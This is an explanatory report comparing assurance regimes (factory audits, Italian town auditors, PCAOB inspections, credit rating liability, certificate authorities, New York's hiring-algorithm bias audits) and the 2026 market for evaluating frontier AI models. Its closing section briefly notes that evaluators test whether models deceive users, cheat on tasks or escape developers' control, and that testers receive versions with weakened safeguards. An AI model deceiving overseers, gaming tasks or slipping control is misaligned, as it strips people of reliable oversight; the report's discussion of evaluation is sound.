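Many global brands send auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on matters such as safety and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. According to Hugill, Short and Toffel's 2021 summary, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

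The finding about payment is consistent with the results from Gujarat, but the evidence is weaker. Nobody assigned auditors or payment arrangements at random, and without back-checks a short list of violations could mean either a lenient audit or a good factory. If a factory fixes three of its ten violations before the same team returns, a team that finds every violation will report ten and then seven, although it was equally strict both times. Suppliers that expect to do well may also be more willing to pay, and brands may send their best-trained auditors to the factories that worry them most. Statistical adjustments can correct only for differences that researchers can measure.

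If the findings do reflect leniency, rotating experienced auditors among factories would keep the benefit of their experience in the trade while reducing the harm from familiarity with a particular factory.

### Italian towns lose their choice of auditor

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets, but a 2011 reform, part of an austerity package, replaced this with random assignment. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired, while the rest of the package took effect immediately. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore use the reform as a natural experiment, comparing towns that had switched with those that had not yet.

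Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement lasted and came mainly from a greater capacity to raise taxes. The effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of falling under the mayor's influence, as one would expect if independence was the cause.

This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of assignment, although the new auditors may also have differed from the old ones in other ways. It measures towns' finances, not how many errors the auditors found or missed. The effects were larger where auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off, because an auditor the mayor picks may be biased but may also know more about the town.

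### Cost, skill and confidentiality

Taking the choice away from clients can be expensive. Gujarat's central fund paid nearly twice the usual price for each audit, and the back-checks cost extra. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform, including pollution control, cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The fee was higher partly because the old one often did not cover the necessary samples.

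A flat fee also works best when the jobs are similar. About nine in ten of the Gujarat plants that filed audits were textile factories, and auditors took the same kinds of readings at each. If one assessment takes a week and another takes three months, a flat fee rewards an assessor for rushing the longer one. Whoever runs the central fund would need to set fees by the size and difficulty of each job, and proposals to pool payment for AI evaluation would face the same problem.

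Random assignment depends on assessors being interchangeable. That was a reasonable assumption in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could take standard pollution readings and more of them wanted work than the new scheme needed. But perhaps only three firms in a country can test the controls of a power station. Choosing at random among those three would ensure competence, but the firms would soon get to know all the clients.

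Assessors also need time to learn how a complex organisation works. If this learning costs 10,000 per new assessor, changing assessors every year costs 30,000 over three years, compared with 10,000 for a single three-year assignment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial audits. But longer assignments also give assessor and client more time to become familiar with each other, and this familiarity may have made the factory auditors more lenient.

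Confidentiality may be the hardest objection to answer. A company that chooses its own assessor can avoid one that also works for a competitor. Under random assignment, it may have to admit an assessor it doesn't know, and a back-check brings in a second one. Readings from a textile plant's chimney reveal few trade secrets, but a software company's source code or a list of its unfixed security flaws could do serious damage if leaked.

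India's national rules treat unauthorised disclosure as professional misconduct and bar auditors from assessing companies in which they have a financial interest. A scheme could also let clients reject an assessor who has a proven conflict of interest. But if clients could keep rejecting candidates without giving a reason, they would soon be choosing their own assessors again.

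## Financial auditors, credit raters and certificate authorities under outside enforcement

Gujarat's new scheme took the choice of auditor away from the plants. Most assurance markets leave that choice with the client, so only an outsider with the power to punish bad work can offset the pressure to be lenient. Companies still choose and pay their auditors and credit raters, and websites still choose and pay the certificate authorities that vouch for their identity. But since 2002, a public body has inspected US auditors, credit raters have faced a greater threat of lawsuits, and browser makers have shut several certificate authorities out of the market.

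### Inspectors take over from peer reviewers

Before the Enron scandal, US auditors needed a state licence and had a peer review every three years, much like firms that sign SOC 2 reports today. The profession paid for these reviews, and critics doubted that they were independent or strong enough. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and penalise the auditors of listed companies. Those companies provide most of the PCAOB's funding, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

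*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) reports that inspectors examine audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditor tested and found. They can therefore often tell a careful auditor from one who did almost nothing, even if both gave the same clean opinion.

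If the evidence does not support the opinion and the firm has no good answer, the PCAOB publishes the deficiency without naming the client. The firm must then do the missing work and improve its future audits. Inspectors also examine the firm's overall quality controls, but the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of those controls secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months.

Most of the pressure on audit firms seems to come from the PCAOB rather than from clients. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research that found little evidence that US companies change auditors after a bad inspection report.

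### Whether audits improved

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Those that left were worse on average than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and had received harsher reviews and inspection reports. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a going concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the coming year. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections raised audit quality by driving out weak auditors.

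The evidence has two weaknesses. A small firm that already planned to leave had little reason to comply with the PCAOB's rules, so its violations may not show that its audits were poor. Going concern opinions are also a doubtful sign of quality. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared them with the PCAOB's findings on individual audits and found that audits with these warnings had more deficiencies. Some auditors may add a warning to protect themselves instead of doing more work.

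Some governments ban the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, even auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection issued more going concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less.

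The difference appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, so the PCAOB seems to have added something to local supervision. However, governments that shield their auditors from the PCAOB may differ from others in ways that also affect audits.

Auditors also seem to carry better habits over to work the PCAOB does not inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients without US listings in 55 countries. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain.

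DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls. The additional adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, which suggests that the increase was not simply due to greater caution. Audit fees also rose.

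Gipper and colleagues tested whether investors trusted audited accounts more once the auditor came under inspection. If a company's profits differ from analysts' forecasts, its share price should move further when investors believe the figures. The researchers measured the three-day price response to these surprises before and after inspection began. The response grew by almost 20 per cent relative to that for foreign companies on US exchanges whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Good news that raised a share price by 5 per cent before inspection would raise it by nearly 6 per cent afterwards.

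The many other rules that the Act introduced at the same time might have caused the change. But the PCAOB phased in its inspections of small auditors over three years, so the researchers could also compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting. They again found a stronger response after inspection. Among large auditors' clients, the effect was even stronger at companies exempt from a major new rule on auditing internal controls, so that rule is unlikely to explain it.

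These results show what investors believed, and investors may have trusted the inspectors too much. The study also cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of penalties. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC has cut the PCAOB's resources and changed its leadership. CFO Dive reports that the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, which the PCAOB inspects, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate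 their quality controls.

The largest audit firms' inspection results have improved sharply. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) compares the four firms' recent results.

| Inspection year | Deficient audits, Big Four | Deficient audits, Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm for 2025, too many for chance to explain the fall. The blog post calculates that the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent if earlier trends had continued. Its explanation, which it describes as speculative, is that firms may have persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings from draft reports. Firms can challenge drafts, and the law keeps those exchanges secret.

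PCAOB staff reported in October that audit quality had improved across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But the deficiency rate would also fall if inspectors became more lenient, so the PCAOB's own figures cannot show whether auditors are doing better work. An independent team would have to re-inspect some of the same audits to find out.

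The PCAOB's new strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). This could waste one of the main advantages of inspecting working papers, which is catching a careless audit before it hurts anyone.

Inspectors need access to working papers, and their budget and leadership must not depend on pleasing the firms or the firms' political allies. Anyone who proposes a similar board for AI evaluators has to meet both conditions.

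### Lawsuits and cautious credit ratings

Investors can sue over bad assessments even where there is no inspectorate, but usually only after losing money. Lawsuits should work better for credit ratings than for most assessments, because everyone can see when a borrower defaults.

In 2007 and 2008, many highly rated investments built from mortgages and other loans defaulted. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Before the Act, rating agencies had successfully claimed that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech, so investors had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the Act, investors need only prove that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

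*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) studied corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and found no sign that they became more accurate after the Act. The odds that a bond had a speculative grade, which marks it as risky, were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in the price of a company's bonds after a downgrade shrank from 1.02 per cent before the Act to 0.65 per cent after it, and the average fall in its share price shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 per cent.

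Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors may sue an agency that gave a high rating to a company that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives.

Suppose an agency thinks a bond deserves a good grade and has a 2 per cent chance of default. If a default would lead to a lawsuit costing 5 million, giving the good grade has an expected cost of 100,000. A thorough investigation would give the agency a complete defence but cost 150,000. Lowering the grade would cost only 40,000 in lost goodwill. The cheapest choice is to lower the grade without learning anything new about the borrower. If agencies often do this, investors have good reason to pay less attention to downgrades.

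The false-warning figure is weak evidence on its own, because most speculative bonds don't default in any given year, even when the grade is right. The smaller price reactions are stronger evidence, but they have at least two other possible explanations. One is that agencies had less information. The Act ended an exemption that had let companies share private information with rating agencies more freely, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that downgrades became less timely as a result.

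Dimitrov and colleagues also included the financial crisis in their "before" period. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam) examined 1,180 rating events and found that downgrades moved prices most during the crisis. Some of the later decline may therefore reflect a return to normal, although Dimitrov and colleagues did adjust for economic conditions.

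Jankowitsch and colleagues instead compared the years after the Act with those before the crisis. Downgrades of simple bonds, such as those from companies with few lines of business, moved prices by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more after the Act. The effect of downgrades on complex bonds' prices did not change significantly, perhaps because investigating these bonds still cost agencies more than it was worth.

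Even the improvement in simple bonds may owe little to the threat of lawsuits. The Act also told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. That reliance had given investors a reason to want high grades, accurate or not. Insurers and mutual funds were still subject to rules or mandates based on ratings, and the improvement came mainly from bonds they seldom held.

Caution can harm the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. Another part of the Act made agencies liable for ratings that companies quoted in the official documents for new securities, and the agencies responded by refusing permission to quote them. The market for securities backed by loans froze, and the SEC suspended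 its requirement that the documents for those securities include ratings.

Liability therefore works only when failures are visible, someone can prove that careless work caused the loss, and the assessor has something to lose from a needless warning. Few assurance markets meet either of the last two conditions.

### What a website's certificate promises

Browser makers can act against a certificate authority without proving a loss. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a file that ties the web address to an encryption key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. For some certificates, it also checks which organisation is behind the site.

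Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep a list of certificate authorities they trust. If an authority is missing from a browser's list, people visiting a site it vouches for see a security warning instead. Any authority on the list can generally vouch for any website, so criminals who break into the weakest one can impersonate a bank that has never dealt with it.

Authorities must pass regular audits, usually once a year, to stay on the lists. Accountancy firms do many of these audits under a standard called WebTrust, and accredited bodies do others under European standards. The authority chooses and pays its auditor. All three authorities in the table had undergone audits before browser makers stopped trusting them.

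| Authority | Main problem | Browser makers' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, Netherlands (2011) | An intruder created more than 500 false certificates | Removed it within days | Bankruptcy in September 2011 |
| Symantec, United States (2017–18) | Poor supervision of partners that issued certificates in its name | Phased out its old certificates by late 2018 | Sale of the business to DigiCert |
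| Entrust, United States (2024) | Repeated errors and slow corrections | Stopped trusting new certificates from its existing system | Sale of the business to Sectigo |

DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July 2011 but kept it from the public. In late August, an Iranian user reported that Chrome had rejected a certificate for Google's website. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate, which could have let someone read users' email. Fox-IT also found outdated software and a weak password that opened all the servers that issued certificates, basic faults that a rigorous audit should have caught.

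Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found suspicious certificates from one of its partners in public records. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and that these had harmed nobody.

Entrust's errors were more technical. In 2024, for example, it resisted quickly replacing more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to its policies, because replacing them would disrupt customers. Google cited a pattern of such failures and broken promises to improve. An investor suing over a missing link would have struggled to show any loss, but browser makers could treat the errors as a sign of how Entrust would handle a serious one.

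Mozilla has also penalised an auditor. In 2016 it found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated security method. Mozilla said it would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems.

### How public logs expose errors

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks partly because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had issued. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to come with proof that the authority submitted them to these logs.

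A log's operator can add certificates but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. Software converts each certificate into a short code called a hash, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any certificate would change the final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier hash could detect the change. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, because 30 rounds of pairing reduce a billion entries to one.

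Auditors usually check a sample. If one certificate in 10,000 is faulty, an auditor who examines 500 at random has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a faulty one. A program can check every certificate in the logs for formal errors, if someone has written the right test.

The logs also let people who know more than the auditor check the work. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can tell that something is wrong if another one appears for its address. An outsider reading a penetration test has no such knowledge. But a logged certificate can look correct even if the authority never checked who applied for it, and many small websites never look for certificates in their name.

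In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Deepak Kumar and colleagues found that formal errors in certificates had fallen sharply since 2012 and affected only 0.02 per cent of those issued in 2017. Automation helped, and fear of exclusion may have too. Much of the improvement came from a few large authorities that consistently issued correct certificates, while many small ones still made mistakes.

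### The power of browser makers

Exclusion works best when bad assessments also hurt the gatekeeper. They hurt browser makers, whose users suffer when a certificate authority vouches for an impostor. Browser makers also don't earn a fee for each certificate, whereas Verra earns more when it issues more carbon credits.

But a browser maker that suddenly rejects a large authority may lose users to competitors, because millions of sites stop working properly in its browser. DigiNotar was small enough to remove in days, while Google took about a year and a half to phase out Symantec's certificates. A large authority may therefore get more time to improve than a small one that makes the same mistakes.

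Private companies having this much power is a reasonable concern. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and also runs a certificate authority that competes with those it judges. An excluded authority has no independent tribunal to appeal to, and its customers must replace their certificates even if they did nothing wrong. Openness provides some protection, since Mozilla discusses many cases on public forums where authorities can respond, and outsiders can check much of the evidence in the logs. Each browser maker also reaches its own decision.

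The European Union limited this power in its 2024 digital identity law, which requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities approved by member states. Hundreds of researchers had warned that an earlier draft could force browsers to keep trusting an unsafe authority. The final law allows browser makers to take precautions if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify regulators. If the national supervisor investigates and decides not to withdraw the certificate's approved status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. This gives authorities a form of appeal, although the supervisor may be defending its own earlier approval.

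## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law gives nobody the power to refuse an audit because they distrust the auditor, as browser makers can with audits of certificate authorities. It offers early evidence of what happens when a government requires AI audits without licensing the auditors.

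### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or make recommendations about job applicants or employees up for promotion, such as a program that ranks CVs. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's final rule, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

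Suppose two shops use the same program to rank applicants. The shop that gives the program's score 51 per cent of the weight and an interview 49 per cent needs an audit, while the shop that weights them equally does not. Applicants cannot see the weights.

An employer with a covered tool must get an audit every year, publish a summary on its website, and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

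The rules set few requirements for auditors. An auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city requires no exam, registration or licence. The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, so a careless auditor risks losing clients but not the right to practise.

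### What the impact ratio measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.75 |
| C | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.875 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not as proof. Group B's ratio is below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

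If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide bias when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

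The impact ratio also does not measure validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app were equally wrong about every group, its impact ratios would also be close to 1. A lower ratio, such as 0.75, might reflect a real difference in relevant qualifications, but the required audit does not investigate whether it does.

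Auditors can also ignore disability, pregnancy and age, because Local Law 144 requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The law would not have required an auditor to check for that.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent). Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weaker evidence about other employers, such as those of warehouse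 staff.

The 95 per cent of employers with no public audit may not all have broken the law. Some might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that theirs was exempt. Others might have been waiting for an auditor, or have hidden an unfavourable report. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is right. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 10 per cent if 180 did.

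The researchers emailed the employers and received 26 replies, 23 of which said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers gave up the tools. An employer may therefore have no audit because the law led it to stop using them.

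Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.6 creates a 5 per cent chance of a discrimination case that would cost $2 million. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000. The maximum fine for a year of daily violations is about $547,500. If the city has a 2 per cent chance of catching the employer, the expected fine is about $11,000, so hiding the audit is much cheaper.

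Some employers seem to have withheld unfavorable audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry believed that many tools, perhaps most, would have ratios below that level.

A larger collection makes the published results look less selective. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53 per cent of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the apparent conflict with the smaller collection, in which 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If audits had 23 ratios each, as the city's worked example does, and each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42 per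 cent of audits would include at least one.

### How auditors described the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Many complained that the law left too much room for interpretation about which tools it covered. One said that the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

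The researchers also read 46 public comments on the city's draft rules. Software vendors pressed for narrower definitions, while civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept it. Penetration testers' clients narrowed the scope of their assessments by leaving out their weakest servers, but an employer in New York could leave out the whole tool.

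Neither the auditors nor the researchers were neutral about how many tools the law should cover, because auditors sell more audits if it covers more tools and some of the researchers had submitted comments. But employers also told Wright and colleagues that they were exempt, which is separate evidence that the definition mattered.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. They had backgrounds in fields such as statistics, software engineering and occupational psychology. Some advised the clients they audited, while others thought this incompatible with independence and avoided calling themselves auditors. Some employers had another department do their early audits, on the grounds that it was independent. The final rule appears to forbid this, because it bars employees of the company that uses the tool from auditing it.

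Even careful auditors depended on data from clients and vendors. Vendors were often reluctant to share it, and some auditors encountered confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers. Auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit inferred data. One client had no records of gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Even correct calculations from such figures may reveal nothing about the tool.

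The rules also gave auditors little guidance on choosing a sample. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, adds that auditors may leave out data from particular periods if the published report discloses this.

### Random scores and missing applicants

Gerchick and colleagues found 44 published audit reports, some containing several audits, by 11 auditors. Most used records of real applicants, but the law allows test data when there are too few records for a statistically significant result. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour a group only by chance, so those audits could not show how the tool treats people.

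Missing information was far more common. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the invented employer above had another 50 applicants of unknown race, all of whom belonged to Group C. If the tool rejected them all, C's selection rate would be 70 out of 250, or 28 per cent, and its impact ratio would fall from 0.875 to 0.70. If the tool selected them all, C's rate would be 48 per cent, higher than A's.

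Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the real audits. They found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants came from the group in question. The figure was 28 per cent if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' data. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Averaging the data across companies could also hide bias at one of them.

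Auditors made some of the errors themselves. In some reports, the selection rate did not equal the number of applicants selected divided by the number who applied. One auditor gave "passes" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing result. But the researchers attributed only a small subset of the problems to breaches of the city's rules, and most could occur in an audit that followed those rules.

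### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

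The state's review in effect rechecked the regulator's work. The state's 17 cases were not proven violations, but the gap between its count and the city's is too wide to be explained by a few borderline judgements. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so they may have missed faults that a routine check would have caught.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. Applicants also had to know that an employer was using a covered tool before they could complain, and an employer that ignored the law was unlikely to tell them.

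The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because they would let inspectors test an employer's claim to be exempt.

DLA Piper advised employers in January 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. DCI Consulting, which performs these audits, gave the same advice in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among developments showing where regulation of AI in employment was heading. It also listed an Illinois law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires employers to disclose their use of AI and prohibits using it to discriminate. Local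 Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to publish evidence of possible discrimination but does not itself forbid discrimination.

### Unqualified auditors or an avoidable law

One explanation for the weak results is that anyone could be an auditor. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn that organisations that train and certify AI auditors may compete by lowering their standards. They want governments to set minimum requirements. The random scores and arithmetic errors in New York suggest that some auditors would have benefited from such requirements.

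The evidence more strongly supports the other explanation, that employers could avoid the law. An exam for auditors would not have made any of the 23 employers who said they were exempt get an audit, or forced anyone to publish an unfavourable report. The city also failed to catch violations, which made avoiding the law even less risky.

The law's design also explains much of the weakness in the audits that employers did publish. The required calculations are simple enough to automate, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their audit firm built to do so in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Even a highly qualified auditor who did only what the law required would have ignored disability and used the median score instead of the employer's real cut-off.

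None of this shows that auditors' qualifications are unimportant, because nobody has compared qualified with unqualified auditors in New York or repeated a sample of the audits with full access to the tools and data. An employer that can declare itself exempt also has little need to look for a lenient auditor. Gujarat's polluting plants had fewer ways to escape an audit, and many got false readings from certified auditors they chose and paid. If New York closed its loopholes but let employers keep choosing their auditors, it could face the same problem.

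## The market for evaluating frontier AI models in 2026

New York's bias audits apply one formula to one kind of program. Nobody has a comparable formula for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the same model can draft a contract, tutor a child or search a bank's software for security holes. Outside evaluators test a model for a few serious dangers, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. The model's developer usually decides who may test it, how long they have and how much inside information they get.

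### Who evaluates frontier models

Some evaluators are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that on 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can learn what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

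A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, but the public may not learn how it judges a model. In August 2026, the White House reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies will know the details. Secrecy can help when it stops developers from learning the test questions and training their models to pass, but here the details will be kept from the public and known to the companies whose models face vetting. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has taken a better approach in a separate programme that scores models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation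 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Specialist research groups also evaluate frontier models. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their users or developers. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Most of METR's income comes from donations. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, but accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. It also receives some income from governments, including support from the British institute and payment from the European Union's AI Office for technical advice. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

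Accountancy and security firms serve a much wider market, mostly companies that build or use ordinary AI products. These firms know how to examine a company's records and controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance firms understand governance and evidence, and that neither skill automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells AI assurance.

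### What an evaluation tests and what an audit adds

An evaluation starts with a particular worry, for example that a model could break into a company's network without human help. The evaluators then work through these steps:

1. They build tasks that stand in for the danger, such as a practice network with a hidden file to retrieve.
2. They connect the model to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and keep track of its work.
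3. They set limits on time, computing power and the number of attempts.
4. They score the attempts.
5. They judge what the scores imply about the danger in the real world.

Other evaluations test what a model tends to do without being asked, such as cheating on a task, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

As in a penetration test, success is easier to interpret than failure. A model that retrieves a hidden file has proved that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or may have had a poor scaffold or too few attempts. If a model can complete a task one time in ten, a single run has a 10 per cent chance of revealing this, and 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰).

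An audit examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as using deep and secure access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. If a public chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, an evaluation would confirm this. An audit might also find that employees use a version without that safeguard, or that a thief with one stolen password could copy the model.

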